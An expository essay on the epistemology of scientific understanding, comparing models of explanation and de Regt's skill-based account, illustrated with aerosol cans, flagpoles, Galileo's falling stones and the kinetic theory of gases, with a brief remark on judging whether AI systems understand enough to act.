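# Scientific understanding and explanation: judging whether a person or an AI system understands enough to act

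## What a claim to understand says beyond a claim to know

Understanding is a cognitive achievement that people ascribe to one another in daily life, teaching and science. They say, for example, that a mechanic understands engines or that a doctor understands why a patient has a fever. Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge, mostly accept that a person can know many things about a subject and understand little of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook. Philosophers disagree about what that student lacks. This matters in practice because people entrust repairs, prescriptions and decisions to those who claim to understand, and somebody has to judge whether they do.

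Anna and Tom both know that a sealed spray can bursts in a fire. Anna has read the warning on the label and trusts it. Tom can explain why the warning is there. The can holds gas at a fixed volume, so the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, and enough heat will push it past what the metal can withstand. Tom can also calculate the pressure. In an exercise from Thompson Rivers University's *Ideal Gases*, someone throws a can containing gas at 1344 torr (about 1.8 atmospheres) and 23 °C into a fire at 475 °C. The absolute temperature rises from 296 to 748 kelvin, a factor of roughly 2.5, and the pressure rises by the same factor to 4.47 atmospheres.

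The difference between the two shows when the circumstances change. Anna may well think a used-up can is safe to burn because it is empty, but Tom knows that a can with no hair spray left still contains propellant gas. Tom's rule also applies to a can in a hot car. In the University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature*, a can at 24 °C and 360 kilopascals warms to 50 °C, which by that rule raises its pressure to about 390 kilopascals. That temperature is just over the limit printed on the can, but the pressure rises by less than a tenth, far less than in a fire. Tom can also explain that, to prevent a burst, the can must stay cool or the gas must have a way out. Chadwick (2019), in a trade-press article on aerosol testing, lists three ways an overheated can discharges its contents, which are through a pressure release mechanism, a tear in the side wall or a parted seam.

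### Kinds of knowing and understanding

Anna and Tom both know that something is so. This differs from knowing how to do something. A worker at a recycling yard may know how to vent old cans, step by step, without ever having asked what the venting is for. Tom also has *understanding-why*, which means understanding why a particular thing is so. An engineer who designs aerosol cans also understands how propellant, valve, seam and temperature affect one another across the whole range of use. Philosophers call this *objectual understanding*, the understanding of a whole subject or system.

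English obscures some of these differences. "She understands that her class starts in an hour" means little more than that she knows it, though Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, noticed that "understands" sounds a little more open to correction. "She knows the New York subway" is more ambiguous, with at least three readings. It can mean that she has ridden on it, that she has learned many facts about its history and routes, perhaps without ever seeing it, or that she knows how it works, meaning how its parts depend on one another. Only the last comes close to objectual understanding, and Grimm treats it as a kind of know-how. On his account, understanding-why has the same sort of object on a smaller scale. Someone who understands why a cup of coffee spilled, for example, grasps what made the difference between its spilling and its staying upright.

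Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding-why is more than knowing a cause. If Tom tells Anna that the can bursts "because the pressure rises" and she believes him, she knows the cause. In Grimm's coffee example, a listener likewise learns from a reliable witness that a knee jostled the table, but may still have no idea whether a harder knock would have spilled the cup, or whether it would have spilled with no knock. Grimm concludes that answering such questions takes cognitive work beyond accepting the report.

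Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* lists Wesley Salmon, James Woodward and Kareem Khalifa among those who say it is, a view that goes back to Aristotle, and Linda Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin, Alison Hills and Henk de Regt among those who deny it. Hills points out that French, German, Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish all distinguish knowing from understanding, which Hannon finds only suggestive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Bradford Skow holds that someone can know why litmus paper turned red (it was dipped in acid) without understanding why, because she has no idea how acid turns it red. But if understanding always required knowing the mechanism, people would understand little in everyday life. People who chop onions seem to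 understand why their eyes are watering, though few of them could describe the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa answers that people in such cases do have some understanding, but not much.

Given this last answer, the dispute matters much less to someone who must rely on Anna. Unlike Tom, she cannot yet say if the used-up can is safe, whether we describe her as having a little understanding or as merely knowing a cause.

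Understanding a theory is different from using it to understand a phenomenon. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned doctrine that burning things release a special substance, but this doesn't mean she understands why wood burns. Hannon gives the example of a devout creationist who has mastered the theory of evolution. He understands what the theory says but doesn't believe that it describes the origin of humanity, so it doesn't give him an understanding of why human beings have the features they have. More simply, a student may solve every gas-law exercise on the page and fail to see that the same laws apply to the can beside the barbecue. In John Greco's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, a theory or model is usually the *vehicle* of understanding, as a map of Manhattan is, while the *object* is the thing in the world, in this case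 the streets themselves. Examiners often test whether someone understands the vehicle, then report that the person understands the object.

### Explanation on the page, understanding in the agent

An explanation answers a why-question, for instance by giving a cause, a law or a mechanism. A chemistry textbook's passage on gas pressure is an explanation even when nobody is reading it, but understanding requires someone who understands. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, describe explanation as a two-place relation, "Theory T explains phenomenon P", and understanding as a three-place relation, "S understands P by means of T", where S is the subject who understands.

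An agent can therefore recite an explanation without a mistake and still not understand, and the same explanation can give one person understanding but not another. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house turned cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. That explanation is enough for someone who knows what a thermostat does. Someone who doesn't know would not see how a warm thermostat led to a cold room, although Hempel noted that he might still be satisfied with the explanation.

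De Regt and his co-editors conclude that having an explanation does not automatically bring understanding, which is an achievement in its own right. So even after checking that an explanation's premises are true and that its conclusion follows, we still need to check whether the person or AI system understands it.

### From *episteme* to Hempel, and the revival

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, which translators have commonly rendered as "knowledge". Since the late 1970s, several scholars of ancient philosophy have argued that "understanding" is closer. On their view, as Grimm (2011) puts it in *The Value of Understanding*, the Greeks were after roughly the ability to see how the parts of the world fit together. Knowledge as philosophers now discuss it can be easy to acquire and isolated from other knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about rain can learn that it is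 raining by glancing out of the window. *Episteme* was neither easy to acquire nor isolated. Julia Annas observes that for Plato, someone with *episteme* has a systematic grasp of things, not just a collection of separate truths, and Jonathan Lear says that for Aristotle it includes a grasp of the thing's cause. "Understanding" is still not an exact match, because Plato's *episteme* in its complete form includes tracing things back to the Form of the Good, which no one needs to do to understand why a cup of coffee spilled.

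Later epistemologists turned to single propositions and what entitles a person to believe them. The reason is uncertain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two possible reasons, the challenge of scepticism in the Hellenistic period and the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which made it urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones.

Philosophers of science neglected understanding more deliberately, and Hempel supplied the reasons. On his model, an explanation is an argument that derives what happened from general laws and particular circumstances. He granted that explaining something *to a person* means making it intelligible to that person, but whether an account does this depends on the person's beliefs, intelligence and critical standards. He compared explanation to mathematical proof. An argument may completely convince a beginner without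 being a proof by a mathematician's standards, so mathematics needs a concept of proof that does not depend on who is convinced. Scientific laws likewise have their evidential support regardless of who tests them, so the theory of science needs a concept of explanation that does not refer to persons. Words such as "comprehensible", he wrote, "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic". He considered how people come to find things comprehensible a subject for empirical research, like Piaget's work on children's standards of proof. Later writers summarized his position as the view that understanding is a psychological by-product of explanation and not a concern of the philosophy of science.

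That summary is a little too simple, because Hempel says outright that scientific explanation aims at understanding, by which he meant the insight that an event fits a general pattern. Hu (2021) collects the passages in *Hempel on scientific understanding*. De Regt had read Hempel as identifying this kind of understanding with explanation itself, which would make the word redundant, and J. D. Trout had read him as inconsistent. Hu replies that Hempel treats the two as different things, since an explanation is a set of sentences and understanding is a psychological state. To make the whole position consistent, Hu proposes that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to *ideal scientists*, who can follow every step and apply the laws to new cases. The quotations support Hu's account of Hempel's stated aim, but the ideal scientists are Hu's own addition, as he admits. They also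 don't help someone judge how far an actual person falls short of the ideal, a question Hempel set aside on either reading.

His critics thought he had set understanding aside for a bad reason. Michael Scriven objected in 1962 that understanding is no more a matter of private opinion than knowing is, and that schools test both in examinations. Elgin (2010) extended the comparison in her review of *Scientific Understanding*, the volume edited by de Regt and his colleagues. Knowledge requires belief, which is a state of mind, yet no one infers that whether somebody knows something is subjective. Talk of use does not make understanding subjective either, because there are facts about what a thing can be used for. An empty shoe can drive in a nail, for example, but an empty sock cannot. This seems right. Even if understanding depends on the subject, it does not follow that she is the final judge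 of whether she understands, and any practice of judging understanding relies on this point.

Philosophers returned to the subject of understanding around the turn of the century. In epistemology, Elgin, Zagzebski and Kvanvig argued between 1991 and 2003 that a theory of knowledge alone misses intellectual goods at least as valuable as knowledge. In the philosophy of science, Michael Friedman had already asked in 1974 for a theory that connects explanation with understanding, but philosophers remained suspicious of the notion until de Regt, from 2004, distinguished genuine understanding from the feeling of it. *The Epistemic Value of Understanding*, a 2009 article, argues against Hempel and Trout that science cannot reach its epistemic aims without the pragmatic aspects of explanation, which involve its users. A collection edited by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, based on a 2005 conference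 in Amsterdam, also appeared in 2009. Its editors doubted that a single definition of scientific understanding is possible, because physicists, biologists and economists go about it so differently. Elgin complained that the book never explained what "understanding" meant.

### What the judge has to decide

Although there is no agreed definition of understanding, a judge can still say a good deal about when a claim to understand is legitimate. The claim is about an agent, so it fails if the agent cannot do what someone with that understanding could do. It is also about some part of the world, so it may fail if the agent is wrong about that part, though philosophers dispute how much error is compatible with understanding. Sincerely believing that one understands is not enough, and people take such claims back when the evidence goes against them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives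 the example of a student who says she thought she understood the subject until she saw her grade, a remark that would make no sense if believing that she understood were enough.

A legitimate claim also has a *scope*, the range of cases and conditions for which the agent makes it. Tom understands why sealed cans burst. If he concludes that a punctured can is safe to burn, he has gone outside that scope, because the propellant in the Calgary exercise is isobutane, which is combustible. The puncture may keep the can from bursting but release gas that feeds the fire. Tom's account of the burst was correct, but it didn't show that he understood the hazards of burning aerosols.

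The judge has four decisions to make, and the order matters. She first has to decide whether understanding in this case requires a correct explanation, skill in using one, a true picture of the thing, or some mixture. She has to set this standard before choosing a test, because otherwise she will tend to test whatever is easiest to ask about. She then decides what grounds to accept for thinking that the agent meets the standard, which means asking where the understanding came from and how far to trust the agent's confidence and fluency. Third, she chooses questions and tasks that would show a difference between someone like Anna and someone like Tom. Finally, she sets the threshold for action, which depends on what is at stake. Anna knows enough to keep cans out of a bonfire, but it would be reckless to let her write the disposal rules for a recycling yard.

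The same decisions now arise for machines. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model can produce Tom's explanation of the can on request, but so can a book contain it. We can judge from the text whether it explains the phenomenon, but not whether the model understands it. When a model only produces text for a person to read, that person can apply her own understanding before anything happens. A system that runs programs, changes records or operates equipment may act before anyone has read its reasons, so whoever authorises it has to judge beforehand how it will cope if the can turns out to be used up, vented or full of something else. Long experience has shown that a person who explains a thing in her own words can usually answer the next question too. For a machine, we need separate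 evidence that the ability to explain comes with the ability to answer further questions.

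## Deciding whether to require an explanation

The simplest standard a judge could set is that anyone who claims to understand something must have an explanation of it. Tom, who can say why a sealed can bursts in a fire, would meet that standard, but Anna would not. But philosophers of science have at least four models of explanation, and an account that counts as an explanation under one model can fail under another. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires an explanation.

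### Four models of explanation

Hempel's model is called "deductive-nomological", from the Greek *nomos*, law. Karl Popper and others held versions of it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel's statement was the most detailed and influential. He required that the derivation from laws be deductive and that its premises be true. To explain why a metal bar rusted, we say what the bar was made of and how damp the air was, add a law that such metal rusts in such air, and deduce that the bar rusted.

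The best-known counterexample to Hempel's account is a flagpole. A 12-metre pole casts a 16-metre shadow when the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the length. We can deduce the pole's height just as validly from the shadow's length, the same angle and the same law, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 12 metres tall. Both arguments meet Hempel's requirements, but only the first is an explanation, so a student can do the trigonometry perfectly in both directions without knowing what explains what.

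Wesley Salmon answered in a 1984 book that an explanation must trace causes. The pole causes the shadow by blocking sunlight, but the shadow has no effect on the pole. Salmon drew nearly all his examples from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes how later philosophers, the "new mechanists", applied the idea to the life sciences. For them, an explanation describes the parts of a mechanism, their arrangement and the steps by which they produce the result. An explanation of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, for example, describes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A randomised trial may establish that a drug makes patients recover, but on this view it doesn't explain the recovery, because it doesn't identify the mechanism.

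The mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver regards Hodgkin and Huxley's famous model of the nerve pulse as only a sketch, because it does not specify how molecules open and close the channels. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The example of Tom's can supports the critics, since a list of every collision between gas molecules and the wall would obscure the one fact that matters, that the gas got hot.

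Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher thought that explanations work by unifying. For Friedman, science explains by reducing the number of separate phenomena that we have to accept. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules in motion, accounts for how pressure varies with volume, how it varies with temperature, and how fast different gases leak through a small hole. Kitcher held that an argument explains when it belongs to a small stock of patterns from which a great many conclusions follow. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, borrows an example from Paul Thagard, in which a cell stops doing its job because an outside agent got in along some pathway and disrupted it. The same pattern explains different diseases, depending on whether the agent is a bacterium, a virus or an autoimmune cell. Kitcher could also say why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height.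 We already explain the sizes of things by how people made them or how they grew, and this works even for things that cast no shadow, so a second pattern that derives heights from shadows would add nothing.

In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward judged Salmon's book the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's. Under the model Woodward himself set out in 2003, an explanation must correctly answer some counterfactual questions, which he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, or w-questions. Suppose a firm hires Jones because of his long experience in the industry. Charlie knows that Jones has the experience and got the job. But if Charlie thinks Jones would have got the job without the experience, he can hardly know that Jones was hired because of it.

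Woodward ties these questions to interventions, which are changes to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Sawing two metres off the flagpole would shorten the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the pole. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding up the needle wouldn't prevent the storm. Tom's rule about pressure and temperature can be used to answer many such questions. Of the four models, Woodward's is the most useful to someone deciding what an agent may do, because acting means changing something. With it alone, she can't tell how far the answers will hold outside the range anyone has checked, so she will often want to know the mechanism as well.

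### Strevens and Khalifa on why understanding needs one

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically "just in case they grasp a correct scientific explanation of that phenomenon". Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if".

To grasp an explanation, in Strevens's sense, is to grasp both that what it states is true and how its parts fit together to yield the thing explained. This takes more than knowing the parts. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity were exactly right. A student knows its laws, and a reliable teacher has told her that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. She knows every part of a correct explanation, but Strevens says she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold if she can't see how Newton's laws entail them. He describes grasping as a direct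 apprehension and admits that he has no theory of it. This makes his account hard to use for judging understanding, because grasping is the only difference between this student and one who understands, and he doesn't analyse it.

The explanation also has to be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of this story and feel that they understand, but they do not understand how the canyon formed. Strevens does count some idealized models as correct, although they contain falsehoods. He does not require people to be able to construct the explanation themselves, though he considers that ability strong evidence of understanding. Most of us understand the tides by following an account that we could never have put together from gravitational physics.

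What makes an explanation correct depends on the model of explanation. Strevens's model, which builds on Salmon's, starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes any that the event would have happened without. If a rock breaks a window, the explanation leaves out details that affect only how the glass shatters and keeps those that made the difference between the window breaking and not breaking.

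Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) begins from the fact that understanding comes in degrees. For Khalifa, a person only needs an approximately true belief that some particular thing explains a fact to have minimal understanding of why it is so. Once Tom has told Anna that the can bursts because the pressure rises, she understands a little about why it bursts.

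Khalifa then gives two principles for comparing how well people above this minimum understand. He writes *p* for the fact in question, and *p*'s "explanatory nexus" is the set of all correct explanations of *p*, together with the relations between them. According to the Nexus Principle, a person who "grasps *p*'s explanatory nexus more completely" than another understands why *p* better, other things being equal. According to the second principle, a person understands why *p* better than another if her grasp of the nexus more closely resembles scientific knowledge, again other things being equal. By scientific knowledge he means, roughly, a belief that someone reached by comparing the plausible rival explanations against the evidence and that, because she reached it that way, could not easily have been wrong.

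The relations between causes matter because two people can know the same causes and connect them differently. Heat raises the pressure in a can and also weakens the metal. Someone who thinks the metal weakens only because the pressure stretches it knows both causes of the burst but is wrong about how they are connected, and will give bad advice about a can that is hot but nearly empty.

Khalifa does not choose among the four models. He says that *q* correctly explains why *p* when four conditions hold: *p* is at least approximately true, *q* makes a difference to *p*, *q* meets any reasonable requirement about what exists (for most people, this means *q* is also approximately true), and *q* satisfies the constraints of its field, which may require, for example, a mechanism or unification. How much understanding is enough depends on the context. Khalifa knows that pressing the pedal moves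 his car, which is enough understanding to drive it but far too little to work in a repair shop. This view suits a judge better than Strevens's because she usually needs to know whether someone understands better than the alternative candidate and well enough for the job, rather than whether he understands without qualification.

### Lipton's cases

In "Understanding without Explanation", a chapter in the 2009 collection edited by de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, Peter Lipton argued that a person can understand why something happens without having an explanation. He considered only this kind of understanding. An explanation, he said, gives a person four benefits: knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could have happened, and of how different things fit one pattern. If understanding consists in having these benefits, then a person who gains one of them in another way understands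 without an explanation.

One of Lipton's examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but roughly every two years it appears to slow, move backwards for some weeks and then resume its course. This happens because Earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, and as it overtakes Mars, the line of sight swings backwards, much as a slower car seems to slip back past the trees when we pass it. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery for long enough can see this happen and learn when it will happen again, but she may still be unable to put what she has learned into words. Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit, so in his view she has gained causal knowledge, and therefore understanding, without an explanation. He thought the same of a scientist who has become expert at running a complicated machine but can't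 explain its behaviour.

Strevens answers that a person can grasp an explanation that she can't articulate but someone else could. Khalifa argues against Lipton that if putting things into words matters to understanding, then someone who can do everything the first person can do with the orrery and also give a running commentary understands more. If words don't matter, there is no reason to deny that the first person has an explanation. A mute person can explain in sign language that a switch starts an oscillator, and flipping the switch to show an audience what it does is not very different.

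These replies seem right. She learns from the orrery that the backward motion depends on Earth overtaking the other planet, which is the content of a causal explanation, and she could answer Woodward's questions by setting the planets differently and turning the handle. So her understanding does include an explanation, though she hasn't stated it. That still matters a good deal in practice, because a judge who accepts only a verbal explanation will fail her.

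Lipton's example of necessity is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster. In Galileo's numbers, a large stone falls with a speed of 8 and a small one with a speed of 4. If the two are tied together, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair is also a single body, heavier than the large stone, so it should fall at more than 8. It can't do both, so the assumption must be false. Lipton puts the argument in terms of acceleration and says that anyone who follows it understands why gravitational acceleration must be independent of mass. Yet the argument doesn't explain this, because it only derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption.

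A direct explanation starts from the force of gravity. The Earth pulls on a body of mass *m* with a force *F* = *GMm*/*r*², where *M* is the mass of the Earth, *r* is the distance from its centre and *G* is a constant. The body's acceleration is *a* = *F*/*m*, so the two *m*'s cancel, leaving *a* = *GM*/*r*², which does not depend on the body's mass. They cancel only because the mass that gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists acceleration, which general relativity explains. Galileo's argument includes none of these steps.

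Strevens thinks Galileo's argument persuades us through the physical intuition that a bit of rope makes no difference to how things fall. Someone who follows the argument has grasped part of an explanation if that intuition is part of the correct one, and otherwise has only the impression of understanding. Khalifa says that Galileo refutes a rival explanation, which appeals to weight, and that anyone who knows the correct explanation should be able to rule out that rival too. In his earlier paper, he accepts all of Lipton's cases as understanding and claims only that in each, some correct explanation would give everything the person has and more. In his book he is stricter, and says that Galileo's argument gives only "proto-understanding", which is less than even minimal understanding.

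Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, sides with Lipton. He thinks that requiring an explanation, or a theory as de Regt does, makes understanding more intellectual than it is. Against Khalifa, he gives the example of a student who has memorised from a book that gravitational acceleration depends on the net forces and not on mass. Khalifa had already replied to such examples that a student who learns by rote does understand a little. Even so, someone with a question about two stones tied together would do better to ask a person who has followed Galileo's argument than this student, although only the student has the explanation.

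Galileo's argument may be useful, but it fails as a case of understanding-why without explanation. It proves that weight makes no difference to how fast stones fall by showing that the opposite would be contradictory. That is a reason to believe that heavy stones don't fall faster, but it leaves out what makes them fall as they do. Several philosophers also dispute the proof, arguing that it makes the old view implausible but not impossible.

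Lipton's case of possibility fails more clearly. Gamblers have arranged for Baker, a much better boxer than Able, to go down in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky uppercut. Lipton says that a spectator who knows only about the fix understands why Able won. Strevens thinks the spectator has the wrong explanation, and Khalifa thinks he understands something, though less than a spectator who also knows about the punch. The spectator can correctly say that Able would still have won without the uppercut. But he will also say that Baker would have won without the fix, which is wrong because the punch had nothing to do with the fix. He understands why Able was bound to win by the tenth round, which is a different fact from the one he was trying to explain.

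The remaining case, unification, comes from Thomas Kuhn. Scientists learn from model problems to see that a new problem resembles an old one, often without being able to say how. Khalifa replies that either they have picked up the general pattern without stating it, as in the orrery case, and so do have an explanation, or they lack the pattern and would understand more if they had it.

### Understanding what has no explanation

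In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén is concerned with objectual understanding rather than understanding-why, which he agrees requires an explanation. On his account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she "grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model" of it, or of the parts that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands the phenomenon.

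A dependency model represents what depends on what. It may be a physical model, a set of equations with an interpretation, or a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The dependence need not be causal. Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that a spark causes a fire. A good model also represents what does *not* depend on what, and Dellsén disagrees with Strevens and Khalifa on this point. This information can improve a model without explaining what is being modelled.

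His clearest cases are phenomena that have no explanation. He takes one from Jonathan Kvanvig, who imagines an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right, with nothing to settle which. It goes left. Nothing explains why it went left and not right, but someone who knows that the outcome was pure chance understands the system better than someone who is still looking for a hidden cause. Khalifa objects that the probabilities do explain the outcome. He uses a generous test, on which a factor *A* is relevant to why *E* happened and not *F*, given background conditions *B*, whenever

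P(*E* | *A* and *B* and (*E* or *F*)) ≠ P(*E* | *B* and (*E* or *F*)).

Dellsén describes a case that fails even this test. The electron passes through one of two chance processes, each of which gives it a fifty-fifty chance of going left. Learning which process it went through leaves that probability at one half, so on Khalifa's own test we have learned nothing that explains the outcome, yet we understand better what happened.

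Dellsén thinks the same may hold for the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it, but no accepted theory explains its value. In his view, if nothing explains it, a physicist who has discovered this understands electromagnetism better than one who hasn't. Strevens responds to a similar puzzle about general relativity by saying that physicists understand *with* the theory, in that they can use it to explain other things. But if the theory is fundamental, none of them understands why it is true. This is a fair reply about understanding-why, and Dellsén could accept it. It doesn't contradict his claim that a physicist who knows which facts have no explanation understands the subject as a whole better. As Dellsén says, nobody knows whether the constant's value has an explanation, so radioactive decay is a safer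 example. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular atom decays, and an engineer who knows this won't waste time looking for a trigger.

Dellsén's second kind of case is less convincing. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits. An electron that drops from the third orbit of hydrogen to the second gives up 1.89 electronvolts, which appears as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Bohr's model explained the lines in hydrogen's spectrum in this way. Dellsén says that the model improved our understanding of the atom, although it explained the light and simply assumed the orbits. But atoms themselves give off light of only certain colours. If we count that as a feature of the atom, Bohr did explain something about the atom, and the case doesn't show that we can gain understanding without an explanation.

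The third kind concerns independence. The sun and the moon look almost the same size in the sky by coincidence, though generations of astronomers suspected a connection. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. Someone who learns this understands the matter better because they now know that one apparent size does not depend on the other. Dellsén thinks Galileo's argument also shows that two things are independent. He says it gives only modest understanding, since we don't learn from it what acceleration does depend on. This seems the best account of the argument, because it explains why so many people feel they have learned something from Galileo but still can't say what makes the stones fall as they do.

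Understanding-why therefore requires an explanation, though not necessarily one in words. Objectual understanding does not, as the chance events and independent quantities show. These counterexamples are limited, however. A model of an engine or an economy would be nearly useless if it contained only facts about what doesn't depend on what, and most of the dependencies that make a model comprehensive are ones a correct explanation would cite.

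### Asking for an explanation or for the use of a model

A judge who requires an explanation will ask Tom why the can burst. She can then check whether his answer is true, whether the burst follows from it, and, if she agrees with Khalifa, which other explanations Tom considered and why he rejected them. This is the right request after something has gone wrong, when people need to know the cause and someone else has to be able to check it, as with a fire investigator's finding or a doctor's diagnosis. She should let people draw or demonstrate what they can't put into words. The weakness of this request is that Anna can memorise the answer.

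If the judge requires a dependency model, she will care less about what Tom says than about what he can do with the model he has. She might give him a mixed crate of cans, some full, some used up and some punctured, and ask him to sort them by what a fire would do to each. She should also ask what makes no difference, because people seldom volunteer it. If a can holds only gas, the amount left affects the starting pressure but not the factor by which heating multiplies it. Requiring a dependency model suits someone who will run a system, such as the manager of a recycling yard. An expert who would fail a verbal test because he explains things poorly can meet this requirement, but so can someone whose rule of thumb happens to work for every can in the crate.

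## Deciding whether to require a skill: de Regt's account

Since Anna could memorise Tom's explanation of the bursting can, a judge may prefer to require a skill, namely the ability to use the theory behind the explanation. Henk de Regt has worked on such a standard for most of his career. He published one version with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and a fuller one in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. As Lawler (2018) points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, de Regt had mainly physics in mind, and he asks what a scientific community understands, not what a single scientist does. A judge who applies his standard to one person is therefore extending it.

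### Theories, models and the three conditions

De Regt starts from the fact that a theory explains very little on its own. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, relates force to mass and acceleration, but a physicist can't use it to work out how long a pendulum takes to swing until she decides which forces are acting. She usually treats the bob as a point, the string as weightless and the air as absent, and assumes that the swing is small, so that the force pulling the bob back is proportional to its distance from the middle. She needs these simplifications to derive the time for a full swing, 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length of the string and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. She could not have deduced them from the law or read them off her measurements, and they would be wrong for a wide swing or a bob made of feathers.

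Following Nancy Cartwright and Margaret Morrison, de Regt calls the simplified pendulum a model, which connects the theory to the phenomenon. He argues that skill should be part of the standard because building a model takes judgment, and scientists can exercise that judgment only with a theory they know how to work with.

*From Explanation to Understanding* (de Regt, 2019) repeats the main criterion from de Regt's book, which is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, is empirically adequate (fits what people observe), and does not contradict itself. He defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities of a theory" that make the theory easier to use. These qualities may include simplicity, an appeal to causes, the power to unify different phenomena, and visualizability, which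 is how easily people can picture what the theory describes.

On this definition, no theory is intelligible in itself. The same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another because their training and background knowledge differ. Intelligibility is still not a matter of taste, because de Regt offers a test for it. A theory *T* is intelligible to scientists in a given context "if they can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". That is, they can tell roughly what will happen, and in which direction things will change, before they calculate by how much.

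The three conditions on the explanation are each necessary and together sufficient. A theory that is easy to use but makes false predictions gives no understanding, and neither does an accurate one that nobody can apply. But no single quality is necessary for intelligibility, so a theory that nobody can picture may still be intelligible. Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, since scientists who fail it may be able to use the theory in some other way, such as through great fluency with its algebra. De Regt numbers this test "1" to leave room for others, though he doesn't supply any, as Khalifa's review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* notes.

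### Heating and squeezing a gas

De Regt's standard example is the kinetic theory of gases. Tom's explanation of the can depends on the same theory, which describes a gas as many moving particles that obey Newton's laws. To apply it, physicists build the ideal-gas model, in which the particles are points that don't attract one another and lose no energy when they bounce.

With this model, we can see without calculating anything what a fire does to a sealed can. Heat makes the particles move faster. Faster particles hit the wall harder, and since they cross the can in less time, they also hit it more often. Both changes raise the pressure.

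Suppose instead that we squeeze the gas into half the volume and keep its temperature the same. The particles move no faster than before, so each one hits the wall just as hard. But every cubic centimetre now contains twice as many particles, so each patch of wall is hit twice as often and the pressure doubles, in line with Boyle's law.

The exact formula for the pressure is

*p* = (1/3)*nm*⟨*v*²⟩,

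where *n* is the number of particles per unit of volume, *m* is the mass of one particle and ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squares of their speeds. To derive it, consider one particle in a box of length *L*. It approaches the end wall with speed *v*ₓ and bounces straight back, which gives the wall a momentum of 2*mv*ₓ. It hits the same wall again after a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ. The average force is the momentum divided by the time, or *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Adding up the forces from all *N* particles and dividing by the area of the wall, *A*, gives a pressure of *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/(*AL*). Since *AL* is the volume of the box, this equals *nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩. The particles move in all three dimensions alike, so ⟨*v*ₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨*v*²⟩, and the formula follows.

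A student can put numbers into this formula without thinking about particles hitting a wall. But someone who can picture the particles knows that the speed is squared because faster particles hit both harder and more often. In the fire described earlier, the absolute temperature rose by a factor of about 2.5. Temperature is proportional to ⟨*v*²⟩, so the particles' typical speed rose by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. They hit about 1.6 times as hard and 1.6 times as often, so the pressure rose by a factor of about 2.5. If a student forgot the square and answered 1.6, Tom could tell her that she had accounted for the particles hitting harder but not for their hitting more often.

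The picture also helps a person see when the model will fail. In a gas under great pressure, the particles fill a noticeable part of the space. Halving the volume then more than halves the room they have to move in, which tends to make the pressure more than double. If the particles also attract one another, they hit the wall less hard. The van der Waals model corrects for both effects, and de Regt says that it gave physicists a more detailed understanding of gases. Someone who knows only the formula couldn't guess that it needs correcting, or in which direction.

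But qualitative reasoning has limits. Suppose we replace the gas in a can with the same number of lighter particles at the same temperature. They move faster, but each has less mass, and we can't tell from the picture which effect is greater. To find out, we need to know that temperature fixes *m*⟨*v*²⟩, so the two effects cancel and the pressure stays the same. Tom also can't tell from the picture whether a particular can will survive a hot afternoon. De Regt and Dieks say that the understanding people already have motivates their calculations and guides what they calculate. They do not claim that the qualitative step can replace calculation.

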